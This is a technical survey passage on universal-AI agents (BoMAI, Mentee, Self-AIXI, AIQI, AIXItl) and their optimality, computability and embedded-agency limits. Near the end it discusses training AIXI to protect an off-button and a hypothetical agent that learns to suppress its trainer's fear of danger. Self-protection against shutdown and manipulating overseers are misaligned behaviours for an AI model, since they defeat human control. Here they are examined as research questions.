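At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it would expect to learn about the environment and a human mentor's policy if the mentor chose all the actions. The mentor takes over with a probability proportional to that amount, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, BoMAI finds the most probable environment and follows the best policy for it, whereas AIXI averages over all environments.

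The performance guarantee assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, and that both priors have finite entropy. The priors could cover all computable environments and all computable policies, but BoMAI would then be hopelessly impractical to run. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert and may follow a stochastic policy.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the mentor's takeover probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the probabilities go to zero. The mentor may still have to take over infinitely many times. If the probability in episode i were i^(−0.6), for example, the squares would have a finite sum, but the mentor would take over in about 630 of the first million episodes, and the total would keep growing without limit.

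Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, BoMAI can accurately forecast the reward the mentor's policy would earn. Its forecasts for its own policy also become accurate, as they do for any Bayesian agent. It picks the policy with the higher forecast, so for any positive margin, its expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

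### What "at least as well as the mentor" covers

Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem compares the two policies starting from the history that BoMAI has reached. If BoMAI has already ruined its situation, the mentor in the comparison starts from that ruined situation too. The theorem also covers only the reward within an episode, and only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far outperform humans because it would draw every possible lesson from its observations, but they present this as speculation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only informal arguments that BoMAI would not seek power in the period before the limit.

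*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* extends the approach to Mentee, an agent that doesn't act in episodes and must have a bounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave −30 reward forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

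The two-door example shows how this guarantee differs from one about all policies. To compete with every policy, an agent has to find out what is behind the doors. If Mentee's mentor always waits, Mentee only has to earn 0.6 per step, which it can do forever without opening either door, even though it may be missing another 0.4 per step.

But Mentee can still open a door under this guarantee. If its prior assigns 90 per cent probability to heaven being on the left, it expects 0.9 from the left door and may open it without consulting the mentor. If it is wrong, it gets 0 forever, but the theorem still holds because the mentor would also get 0 from that point on. Cohen and colleagues accept that such an agent can destroy itself while acting on its own forecasts, and claim only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor.

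The emulation claim requires the designer to know π, but with a mentor, the designer can fix the priors without knowing which computable policy the mentor follows, and the agent may end up doing better than the mentor. However, someone has to demonstrate the policy, and the agent matches it only eventually, from whatever situation it has reached by then.

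## Predicting policies or returns instead of only environments

BoMAI and Mentee predict a mentor's policy as well as the environment. An agent can also predict its own policy, or predict how much reward each action will lead to without modelling the environment. The latter two designs avoid AIXI's exhaustive search through future actions, but their mixtures have to cover the agent's own behaviour, which is hard to arrange.

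### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) introduced an agent called Self-AIXI. It has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely, so ζ becomes a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. To choose its next action, it estimates the value in ξ of taking each possible action now and behaving as ζ predicts from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

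AIXI chooses each action on the assumption that it will act optimally at every later step. Self-AIXI optimises only its current action and uses ζ to predict its later ones. Because ζ learns from each improved action, the improvements can accumulate. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves their search selects.

Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI's value in ξ approaches AIXI's, in expectation, on the histories that Self-AIXI generates:

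E[ V*(ξ | h) − V(Self-AIXI, ξ | h) ] → 0

So at best Self-AIXI learns to do as well as AIXI with the same mixture, which may itself stop exploring too early.

Dogmatic priors also work on Self-AIXI. Suppose a computable deterministic policy π has weight p in ζ. This weight can't fall while the agent follows π, because π predicts every action with certainty. If π is worth v, following it is worth at least p · v, and departing from it is worth less than ε under the dogmatic prior. If a designer sets ε below p · v for every history that matters, Self-AIXI copies π's actions for as long as AIXI would and comes as close to π's value as AIXI does.

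### An agent that doesn't know it would swim

The convergence proof needs two assumptions that later authors question. The first is that ζ gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its expected shortfall after the worst next action is not much larger than after the action it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second assumption holds except in some exotic cases, but Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

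In Wyeth's counterexample, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but Self-AIXI may never jump because it isn't sure that it would swim.

Some numbers show how this can last forever. With γ = 0.9, let staying be worth 0.5, jumping and then swimming 0.9, and jumping and then sinking 0. The agent knows all this and considers three policies for itself:

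| Policy | On the island | In the water | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always stays | Swims | 0.50 |
| B | Jumps with probability 1/2 at each step | Swims | 0.15 |
| C | Jumps with probability 1/2 at each step | Sinks | 0.35 |

Only B and C ever jump, so the agent's forecast of what happens in the water depends on their relative weights, which are 3 to 7. It expects to swim with probability 0.3 if it jumps, which makes jumping worth 0.27. Staying is worth more, so the agent stays. Staying lowers the weights of B and C by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

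If the agent were in the water, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim. Its real policy is therefore A, which has positive weight in ζ. Its forecasts of its own actions on the island become perfect, yet its value stays 0.4 below AIXI's. As with a dogmatic prior, the agent never tests the belief that lowers its value, but here the belief is about the agent itself.

Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition, that the agent is almost certain it will keep following its own decision rule. He now marks the theorem based on this condition as broken, because the proof doesn't account for the fact that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

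### AIQI: predicting the return of each action

AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, has no model of the environment at all. Its hypotheses are *return-predictors*. Given the history and a next action, a return-predictor gives probabilities for the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. At each step, the agent does the following:

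1. For each action, it averages the return-predictors' forecasts under their current weights to get an expected return.
2. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest expected return.
3. With probability τ, it picks an action uniformly at random.

The weights depend on how well each predictor forecast earlier returns, but the agent can't calculate a return until H steps have passed. AIQI therefore rotates through N separate mixtures, with N at least H. By the time the agent uses a mixture again, it knows the return from that mixture's previous use.

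Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*. For any ε above zero, suitable settings ensure that, with probability 1, AIQI's gap is at most ε in the long run in every environment of the class. The proof covers geometric discounting and any discounting that falls faster. No deterministic agent can achieve this for small ε, but AIQI can because it randomises. Inq's gap goes to zero, but Inq has to model the environment and plan.

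For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's conditions allow these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random action (τ) | 0.001 |
| Levels for rounding the return (M) | 1,000 |
| Steps in each return (H) | 66 |
| Number of mixtures (N) | 104 |

The proof first shows that the return forecasts become accurate for the agent's own behaviour. The random actions give every short sequence of actions some minimum probability, so the forecasts must also become accurate for plans that the agent rarely tries. The agent then takes nearly the best action at each step, assuming it follows its own policy afterwards. Finally, Kim and Lee bound the current total gap by the loss from the current step plus γ times the expected gap one step later. Applying this bound over many steps leaves only small losses.

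The theorem gives no useful rate of learning. With two actions and the settings above, the proof's bound requires the forecasts of the agent's own future to be accurate to within about 10^(−129).

The same random actions fix the proof for Self-AIXI. On the island, they eventually put the agent in the water, where it will most likely swim. Kim and Lee show that Self-AIXI with a fixed exploration rate is asymptotically ε-optimal without the "sensible off-policy" assumption, where ε depends on the exploration rate. However, like the exploring agents in the previous section, it also tries fatal actions.

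### Emulation with AIQI

A designer can also make AIQI follow a chosen policy at first. Each of the N mixtures is first used before it has been updated on any returns, so with the settings above, the first 104 forecasts depend only on the prior weights. For a computable deterministic policy π, the designer can give 0.99 of each mixture's prior weight to a return-predictor that forecasts the highest return for π's action and zero for any other. AIQI then follows π for the first 104 steps, except when it explores.

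The random actions can change AIQI's value, measured from the first step, by at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.01. The steps after the first 104 carry only about 0.00002 of the discount weight. AIQI's value is therefore within about 0.01 of π's in every environment, and a smaller τ narrows the gap. Its actions never match π's with certainty. In the long run, experience outweighs the prior, and AIQI does nearly as well as the best policy would from the situation AIQI has reached.

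### Learning from someone else's data

By the self-optimizing theorem, AIXI can act almost optimally once another policy has explored enough. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail to do so, even if only ε-optimality is required.

In a simple case of their construction, each episode has two steps and ends with a reward. Pressing button 1 twice gives a reward of 1, pressing button 1 and then another button gives 0, and starting with any other button gives 0.2. Suppose the recorded policy tries every button at the start but, after starting with button 1, presses it again only 10 per cent of the time. In the data, episodes that start with button 1 average a reward of 0.1, and the others average 0.2.

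AIQI learns these averages and avoids button 1, whereas an agent that had learned how the environment works would press it twice. With γ = 1/2, AIQI's value is at least 0.175 below the best achievable. Recorded histories, one proposed remedy for a bad prior in AIXI, can therefore mislead AIQI, because it learns from them the results of the recorded policy's behavior.

### Tests on small games

Both groups ran computable versions of their agents on small tasks. They used context tree weighting, an efficient method that averages predictions based on different lengths of recent history. They compared their agents with an approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures. Catt and colleagues ran each agent once per task for 10,000 steps, and the table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000.

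| Task | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues see no significant difference in the last two tasks. Their version of Self-AIXI still plans, and differs from the AIXI approximation only in that it predicts its own moves inside the simulated futures instead of choosing them at random. The experiments therefore suggest that self-prediction makes planning more efficient, but they don't test an agent that looks only one step ahead.

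Kim and Lee tested AIQI on the grid, rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker, with eight runs per task. In all three, AIQI earned more reward than the AIXI approximation for the same computing time. AIQI took 100,000 steps per run and the AIXI approximation took 10,000, because AIQI doesn't have to simulate 200 futures (40 in the grid) before each action. Kim and Lee note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

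AIQI's settings in these runs were far from those in the theorem. Returns covered 2 to 12 steps, with 9 or 13 rounding levels, and the exploration rate fell to a minimum of 1 per cent. N equaled H, whereas the theorem requires a larger N. The experiments are evidence that skipping planning saves time, but not that AIQI becomes nearly optimal in general environments.

### The grain of truth problem

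The theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI both require a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's mixture must give positive weight to the process the agent has to predict. This process is the agent's own policy for Self-AIXI and the returns from its own policy for AIQI.

The class of all computable hypotheses doesn't obviously satisfy this, because an agent that uses a mixture over all of them is generally not computable. Adding the agent's policy to the class changes the mixture, which can change the agent's policy, and the new policy may also be missing from the class. Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes contain Self-AIXI's policy.

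*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the same problem arises in games. Players who learn about each other need priors that give positive probability to the others' true behaviour. If two AIXI agents play each other, each considers only computable environments, but its opponent is uncomputable.

### How a reflective oracle helps

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

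This last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer at that probability.

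A Bayesian agent can use a reflective oracle to determine which of two actions has the higher value, and can act at random if they tie. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that this solves the problem for the large class of environments that programs with access to such an oracle can generate. For every lower semicomputable prior over this class, a program with the same oracle can carry out the Bayes-optimal policy. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

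Kim and Lee apply this to AIQI. If its return-predictors are all the programs with access to a given reflective oracle, then AIQI is also such a program, and one of the predictors gives the true probabilities of its returns. When several AIQI agents interact under these conditions, each one's policy is eventually within ε of the best response to the others, so their policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth points out that reflective oracles also supply a class containing Self-AIXI's policy. This removes the first assumption in the convergence proof but not the second, since the agent on the island had a grain of truth and still didn't jump.

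*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by mixing over whole universes. Each hypothesis is a program with oracle access that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent is part of what it predicts. Wyeth shows that, given a reflective oracle, one joint mixture and separate mixtures for policies and environments assign any history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice between them makes little difference.

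No computer can run these agents exactly. Kim and Lee also cite a 2025 paper by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor on *limit-computable* grains of truth for arbitrary computable games, known or unknown. Limit-computable means that an algorithm's estimates converge to the right answer, though it may never show how close they are.

### Copying a policy by imitation

An agent can also copy a policy without maximising reward. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes a universal mixture over programs that generate complete histories, including the actions. The agent samples its next action from the mixture's forecast.

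As with AIXI, the agent's own actions don't count as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and agree about how the world responds, but one gives the action "left" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. If the agent sampled "left" and counted it as evidence, the first hypothesis's weight would rise to 0.9, although the agent had learned nothing about the world.

The agent therefore has to learn from demonstrations. For example, a teacher might ask a series of questions, and after each one a hidden coin flip decides whether the teacher or the agent answers. The agent's goal is to give the answer the teacher would have given. It predicts that answer before it knows who will respond, so what it learns from the teacher's answers carries over to its own.

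Let w be the prior weight of the program that describes the world, including the teacher, and let ρ be the probability that the agent has to answer. Ortega proves that

Σ E[ D(target, agent) ] ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) · ln(1/w)

The sum runs over all the questions the agent ever has to answer. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent gives every answer the same probability as the teacher would, and grows as their probabilities differ more.

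The proof first shows that the mixture's total excess prediction error on the questions the teacher answers is at most ln(1/w), as for any universal predictor. Because of the coin flip, the expected divergence on the agent's questions is then ρ/(1 − ρ), the odds, times the expected divergence on the teacher's questions.

If the teacher always gives the same answer to the same question, the bound also limits the expected number of the agent's answers that differ from the teacher's. With w = 2^(−100) and a fair coin, the limit is about 69. It rises to about 624 if the agent has to answer 90 per cent of the questions, because the agent then sees fewer demonstrations. If the teacher answers at random, the agent's and teacher's probabilities differ by more than 0.1 in total variation distance at most about 3,500 times in expectation with a fair coin.

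Ortega shows that a suitable teacher can get the agent to imitate any computable function from questions to answers, including stochastic ones. The designer doesn't need to know the function in advance. But the guarantee fails if the agent can tell when it will have to answer, or if the choice of who answers depends on the answer. For example, a teacher who only demonstrates the easy cases may teach the agent little about the hard ones.

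### A faithful copy of a bad policy

Ortega states that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety. The bound contains no rewards, so it applies equally to good and bad teachers. Suppose a teacher adds 1 to the correct answer of every sum, which makes the world's program 10 bits longer. With a fair coin, the bound on expected mismatches rises by only about 7, and the agent eventually gets every sum wrong. If the teacher instead demonstrates optimal decisions in a class of planning problems, the agent learns to make those decisions.

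The theorem concerns actions over the long run. Unlike the emulation result for AIXI, it doesn't guarantee a similar value from the start. The agent may give dozens of wrong answers first, and if one of them leads into a trap, copying the teacher perfectly afterwards won't recover the lost reward. A designer who knows the world's program can avoid most of these early errors by giving that program a weight of 0.99. With a fair coin and a deterministic teacher, the agent makes an expected total of about 0.01 mismatches over its lifetime. But this requires knowing the teacher's policy in advance, as a dogmatic prior does.

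## Allowing for limited computation and for an agent inside its environment

No computer can run AIXI, because its universal mixture sums over infinitely many programs and no algorithm can tell which of them will ever print another percept. A real machine can at best approximate AIXI, and it has to run the approximation inside the world it acts on, where the computation uses memory and gives off heat. Only some of the earlier results still hold under these two constraints.

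### How far AIXI is from being computable

The proof that no algorithm can compute AIXI uses an environment from an earlier section, which gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows a computable policy π and reward 1 forever once it departs from π. AIXI eventually departs from π, whatever mixture it uses. If AIXI's own policy were computable, π could be that policy, and AIXI would have to depart from the policy it follows, which is a contradiction.

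The easier uncomputable problems are limit computable, meaning that a program's answers converge to the right one. For the halting problem, a program can answer "never halts" while it simulates another program, and change its answer if the simulation stops. *On the Computability of AIXI* argues that any ideal agent should be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it.

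The best value AIXI can achieve after each action is limit computable. It is the expected discounted reward divided by the probability of the history, and a program can approximate both numbers from below. The ratio of the approximations may go up and down, but it converges to the value.

Choosing the action with the highest value is harder because of ties. If two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, their estimates eventually separate, but if both are worth exactly 0.6, each estimate can keep overtaking the other, and a program that always picks the current leader may never settle on one action. To recognise a tie, the program would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any given program halts.

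An agent that accepts a small loss can ignore ties. For example, it can keep its current choice until the estimate for another action is at least 0.001 higher. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch is a real improvement, so the switching stops. The action it settles on is at most 0.001 worse than the best one. These losses add up over successive steps, but with γ = 0.9 they reduce the agent's value by at most 0.01. For any ε above zero, a limit-computable policy can therefore be *ε-optimal*, meaning that its value stays within ε of AIXI's after every history.

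| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, with value as defined here | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, with Hutter's older definition of value | At most one level harder still | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The older definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever. An agent using the older definition chooses the second action.

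The table gives upper limits on the difficulty. The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the paper proves this only for the older definition and for particular universal machines. For the newer definition, it proves the weaker result that exact AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine.

Even ε-optimal AIXI can be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter build a mixture in which an environment with 4/5 of the weight copies an ordinary mixture ξ until the observations spell out a number n. One action then pays 1/2 forever. The other pays 1 forever if the n-th program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The remaining 1/5 of the weight, on ξ itself, can't outweigh this, so the right action is worth at least 0.2 more than the wrong one. Any agent that stays within 0.2 of optimal therefore solves the halting problem with its choices. (A lookup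 table of AIXI's first actions exists, as explained earlier, but nothing in that argument helps anyone fill it in.)

A dogmatic prior still has its effect when AIXI is only approximated. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.01, following π was worth at least 0.3 and departing from it at most 0.0099. Departing therefore loses at least 0.29, so an approximate AIXI that tolerates a loss of 0.1 still has to follow π. Over a finite lifetime, the designer can calculate the smallest margin between following π and departing from it across all histories. Every approximation with a tolerance below that margin copies π exactly.

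Leike also makes the exploring agent BayesExp limit-computable by replacing its two exactly optimal policies with approximately optimal ones. The resulting agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, as long as its horizon grows slowly enough.

### Hutter's AIXItl

If a limit-computable agent has to act after an hour of computing, nobody knows how good its current answer is. Hutter had earlier designed an agent, AIXItl, that always finishes in a fixed time and relies only on programs it can prove don't overestimate their expected reward. It is named after its two main limits, the computing time t allowed to each program per step and the maximum program length l in bits.

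Hutter first considered restricting the mixture to programs within these limits and planning as AIXI does. With two actions and two percepts, looking 44 steps ahead means considering 4^44 futures, or about 3 × 10^26. Even then, the agent would be guaranteed to beat only agents that also search every future. Hutter notes that a chess program that searches this way plays very badly in any reasonable amount of time.

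AIXItl instead searches through programs that choose actions. Each program reads the history and prints an action together with a claim, which is a number stating how much future reward the program expects to earn. A program is *valid* if its claim never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal mixture. The true figure is uncomputable, so AIXItl can't check a claim by calculating it. It looks for a proof instead:

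1. Write down every string of bits up to a set length and check whether it is a proof, in a chosen formal system, that some program is valid. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. At each step, give the remaining programs the history so far and run each for at most t computing steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.
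5. Add the new percept to the history and return to step 3.

The proof search happens only once, before the agent acts. The programs can save their work between steps. They must also be able to continue from histories that other programs helped to create, because the agent may follow a different program at each step.

### What "as well as" means for AIXItl

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that meets the limits on time, length and proof. This means that after every history, the provable lower bound on expected reward that AIXItl acts on is at least as high as the other program's. The comparison does not measure how much reward either of them earns.

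AIXItl therefore gives no credit to a good program that can't justify its choices. If one program has an expected value of 0.9 but can only prove 0.1, and another can prove its full value of 0.3, AIXItl follows the second. Hutter acknowledges this limitation but doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, programs make good choices without some form of justification. He concedes that the justification may not yield a good estimate of reward in a reasonable time.

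AIXItl can also earn less than the reward estimate on which it based its last action. Suppose an agent lives for two steps, and the expected total reward is 0.8 for going left twice, all of it at the second step, but 0.1 for going left and then right.

| Program | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goes left, claims 0.8 | Goes left, claims 0 |
| B | Goes left, claims 0 | Goes right, claims 0.1 |

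Both programs are valid, because neither ever overstates its expected reward. If they are the only ones available, AIXItl follows A at the first step and B at the second, for an expected total reward of 0.1. Following A throughout would have given 0.8. Hutter's theorem still holds, since AIXItl followed the program with the highest claimed value at each step. Hutter mentions a related difficulty with chess, where one player often can't continue another's strategy mid-game.

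The computation time per step is proportional to 2^l · t. With l = 100, there can be about 10^30 programs to run. A computer that could run 10^18 of them per second, each for its full time t, would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. The initial search takes even longer, because its time grows as n² · 2^n for proofs of n bits, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large" and expects it would be very difficult to remove without losing universality.

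The values that programs claim are expected rewards under the chosen mixture, so AIXItl inherits any bias in the prior. Under the dogmatic prior above, no valid program that departs from π can claim a value above 0.0099 (on a scale from 0 to 1). AIXItl therefore takes π's action if some program within the limits can prove that following π is worth 0.02.

### A prior under which nothing can be proved

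Leike found a further weakness in AIXItl that AIXI doesn't share. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

Let q be a program that lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Leike modifies an ordinary universal machine so that it runs q for k steps before producing its k-th output. If q has halted, the machine prints a claim of 2, whichever program it was given.

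Since q never halts, the new machine behaves exactly like the old one. But Peano arithmetic can prove that if q did halt, every program would at some point claim a value of 2, which would make it invalid because values never exceed 1. A proof that even one program is valid would therefore also prove that q never halts, and no such proof is possible. So AIXItl's list of programs stays empty, however high its limits on computation time, program length and proof length.

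Leike calls this the *Gödel prior*. It uses the machine mentioned earlier that needs no extra bits to run ordinary programs. The two machines give every program the same outputs, so they define the same mixture, and AIXI itself isn't affected. The designer could add the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, but the same trick would work against the stronger system. Leike notes that the result applies to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

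He concludes that AIXItl is "needlessly complicated" and that the choice of formal system adds another way to fail. He proposes instead running the limit-computable approximation until time runs out. This method needs no proofs, and it converges to ε-optimal behaviour as the time allowed grows. Hutter had expected AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense" as its limits grow, but the Gödel prior shows that this doesn't hold in general. However, the simpler method gives no guarantee about the action it has chosen when it stops, whereas AIXItl has at least a proved lower bound for the program it is following.

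### Environments that look inside the agent

So far, the environment has responded only to the agent's actions, so two programs that always choose the same actions have the same value, however they work internally. Their values can differ once the programs run on a physical machine inside the environment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised two games that show how.

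In the first, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. They have five steps to trade. Omega will drop its cargo if it is sure that Rob will do the same, but simulating a huge program to find out would take too much computation. Instead, it reads the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer. It agrees only if they contain, in a fixed format, a short program that will drop Rob's cargo and then wait.

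A simple hand-written program wins this game every time, but AIXItl never does, even with an enormous computer and endless repetitions, because it can rewrite only the register that holds Rob's next movement. Even a perfect AIXI in Rob's place would have the same problem.

Emulation doesn't help either. With a suitable dogmatic prior, an AIXI-like agent inside Rob could issue the same movement commands as the winning program, but Omega would still find the wrong code in the registers and keep its cargo. Under the emulation theorem, agents that take the same actions have the same value, but in this game the same actions can earn different rewards.

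In the second game, Omega doesn't need to read any code. Rob and Omega each choose whether to cooperate, but Rob can also look for a way to exploit Omega, which takes a great deal of computation.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | 3 for Rob, 0 for Omega | 1 each |

Heavy computation heats Rob up, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. A program that cooperates without heavy computation gets a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs its whole collection of programs at every step, so it always heats up and gets 1. An AIXItl built into a robot is therefore not superior to every program within the same limits.

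These games don't single out AIXItl, although one can design an environment that punishes any particular agent. The first game rewards any robot that can make a readable commitment, and the second rewards any robot that can stop computing. AIXItl could also win the first game from outside, by writing the program that Rob runs. One proposed repair would let AIXItl do this from inside the robot. AIXItl's "action" would be a complete program, which the robot would run to the end before restoring AIXItl from a backup. This would give AIXItl temporary control over the registers but not over the backup, so an Omega that inspected the backup could cause the same problem.

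Wyeth replies that environments almost never read an agent's code in practice, and finds even the heat example far-fetched. Someone who wants to know what a program will do can usually run it. People would do no better than AIXItl if, for example, a doctor treated them only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern. He also points out that AIXI is uncomputable and so has no code to read. The objection can therefore only concern approximations, which could be designed to choose some of their own computations as actions. If such environments are as rare as he says, the games matter little for most tasks, but they still show that Hutter's guarantee does not extend to a physical AIXItl.

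### Training AIXI to protect itself

A related worry is that AIXI would carelessly destroy the computer it runs on. Each of its hypotheses describes a world in which the agent's actions come from outside, so none identifies that computer with the agent. In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that AIXI could still learn to behave as if it understood that it runs on the computer.

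Whenever someone presses a button that switches AIXI off for an hour, the world seems to AIXI to jump forward by an hour. If it loses reward each time, it will learn to protect the button. Armstrong extends this to a human trainer who controls the reward. The trainer could lower it whenever something dangerous comes near the computer, and raise it when AIXI leaves a repair robot intact. In games like the one with the heat, the trainer could reward AIXI for handing the task to a simpler helper, or for pressing a button that cuts its own computation short. Armstrong doesn't insist that this would work, and he allows that the trainer might need to be unfeasibly intelligent. He concludes that flat statements about what AIXI would never do are wrong as claims about its behaviour.

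Commenters raised several objections. One was that the trainer is solving the problem case by case and hoping that AIXI will generalise. AIXI might generalise wrongly and learn that it loses reward when a human *notices* danger. It could then remove the trainer's fear and experiment with nuclear weapons. Another objection was that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see through the arrangement.

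A third objection was that training only changes the prior. If AIXI's life begins with a training history s₀, it afterwards assigns a later history s the probability

P′(s) = P(s₀ followed by s, given s₀)

A designer who can write down a good prior P′ might as well build it in directly instead of using training. But a trainer may be able to recognise danger without being able to describe it in advance.

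Training also works only if the agent survives its mistakes. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good. It can't learn from this, so he concludes that a robot must have some survival skills built in. Rewards also can't teach AIXI to do something that its actions can't bring about. Armstrong's button would help in the heat game because it adds an action that stops the computation. Without an equivalent action for Rob's registers, no amount of reward would get Omega to trade.

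### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to turn such informal criticisms into theorems. In a short note with the same title, Wyeth (2025) says he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and hadn't found one.

*Joint AIXI* is a variant of AIXI that treats the whole history, actions included, as one sequence and predicts it with Solomonoff's universal mixture. Ordinary AIXI uses only percepts as evidence, but in joint AIXI a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions. This is the most direct way to make AIXI regard its actions as part of the world, and researchers generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

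It can fail in a simple environment, where each percept is a single bit that copies the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the mixture repeatedly assigns a non-negligible probability to the next percept not matching, so the total probability it gives to the correct percepts falls to zero. In ordinary AIXI's mixture, that probability can never fall below the prior weight of the copying environment.

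An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and no algorithm can generate them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the theorem does not show that the agent would act badly, even in this environment.

The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can total less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 restores some of the learning. The agent then learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but they leave the question open.

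These theorems are about what joint AIXI can predict, and they don't cover code-reading, heat or self-destruction. Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI based on reflective oracles is a better model of an embedded agent, partly because it is no harder to compute than the environments it considers and a limit-computable oracle exists for it. This version still assumes unlimited computation, and they say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.
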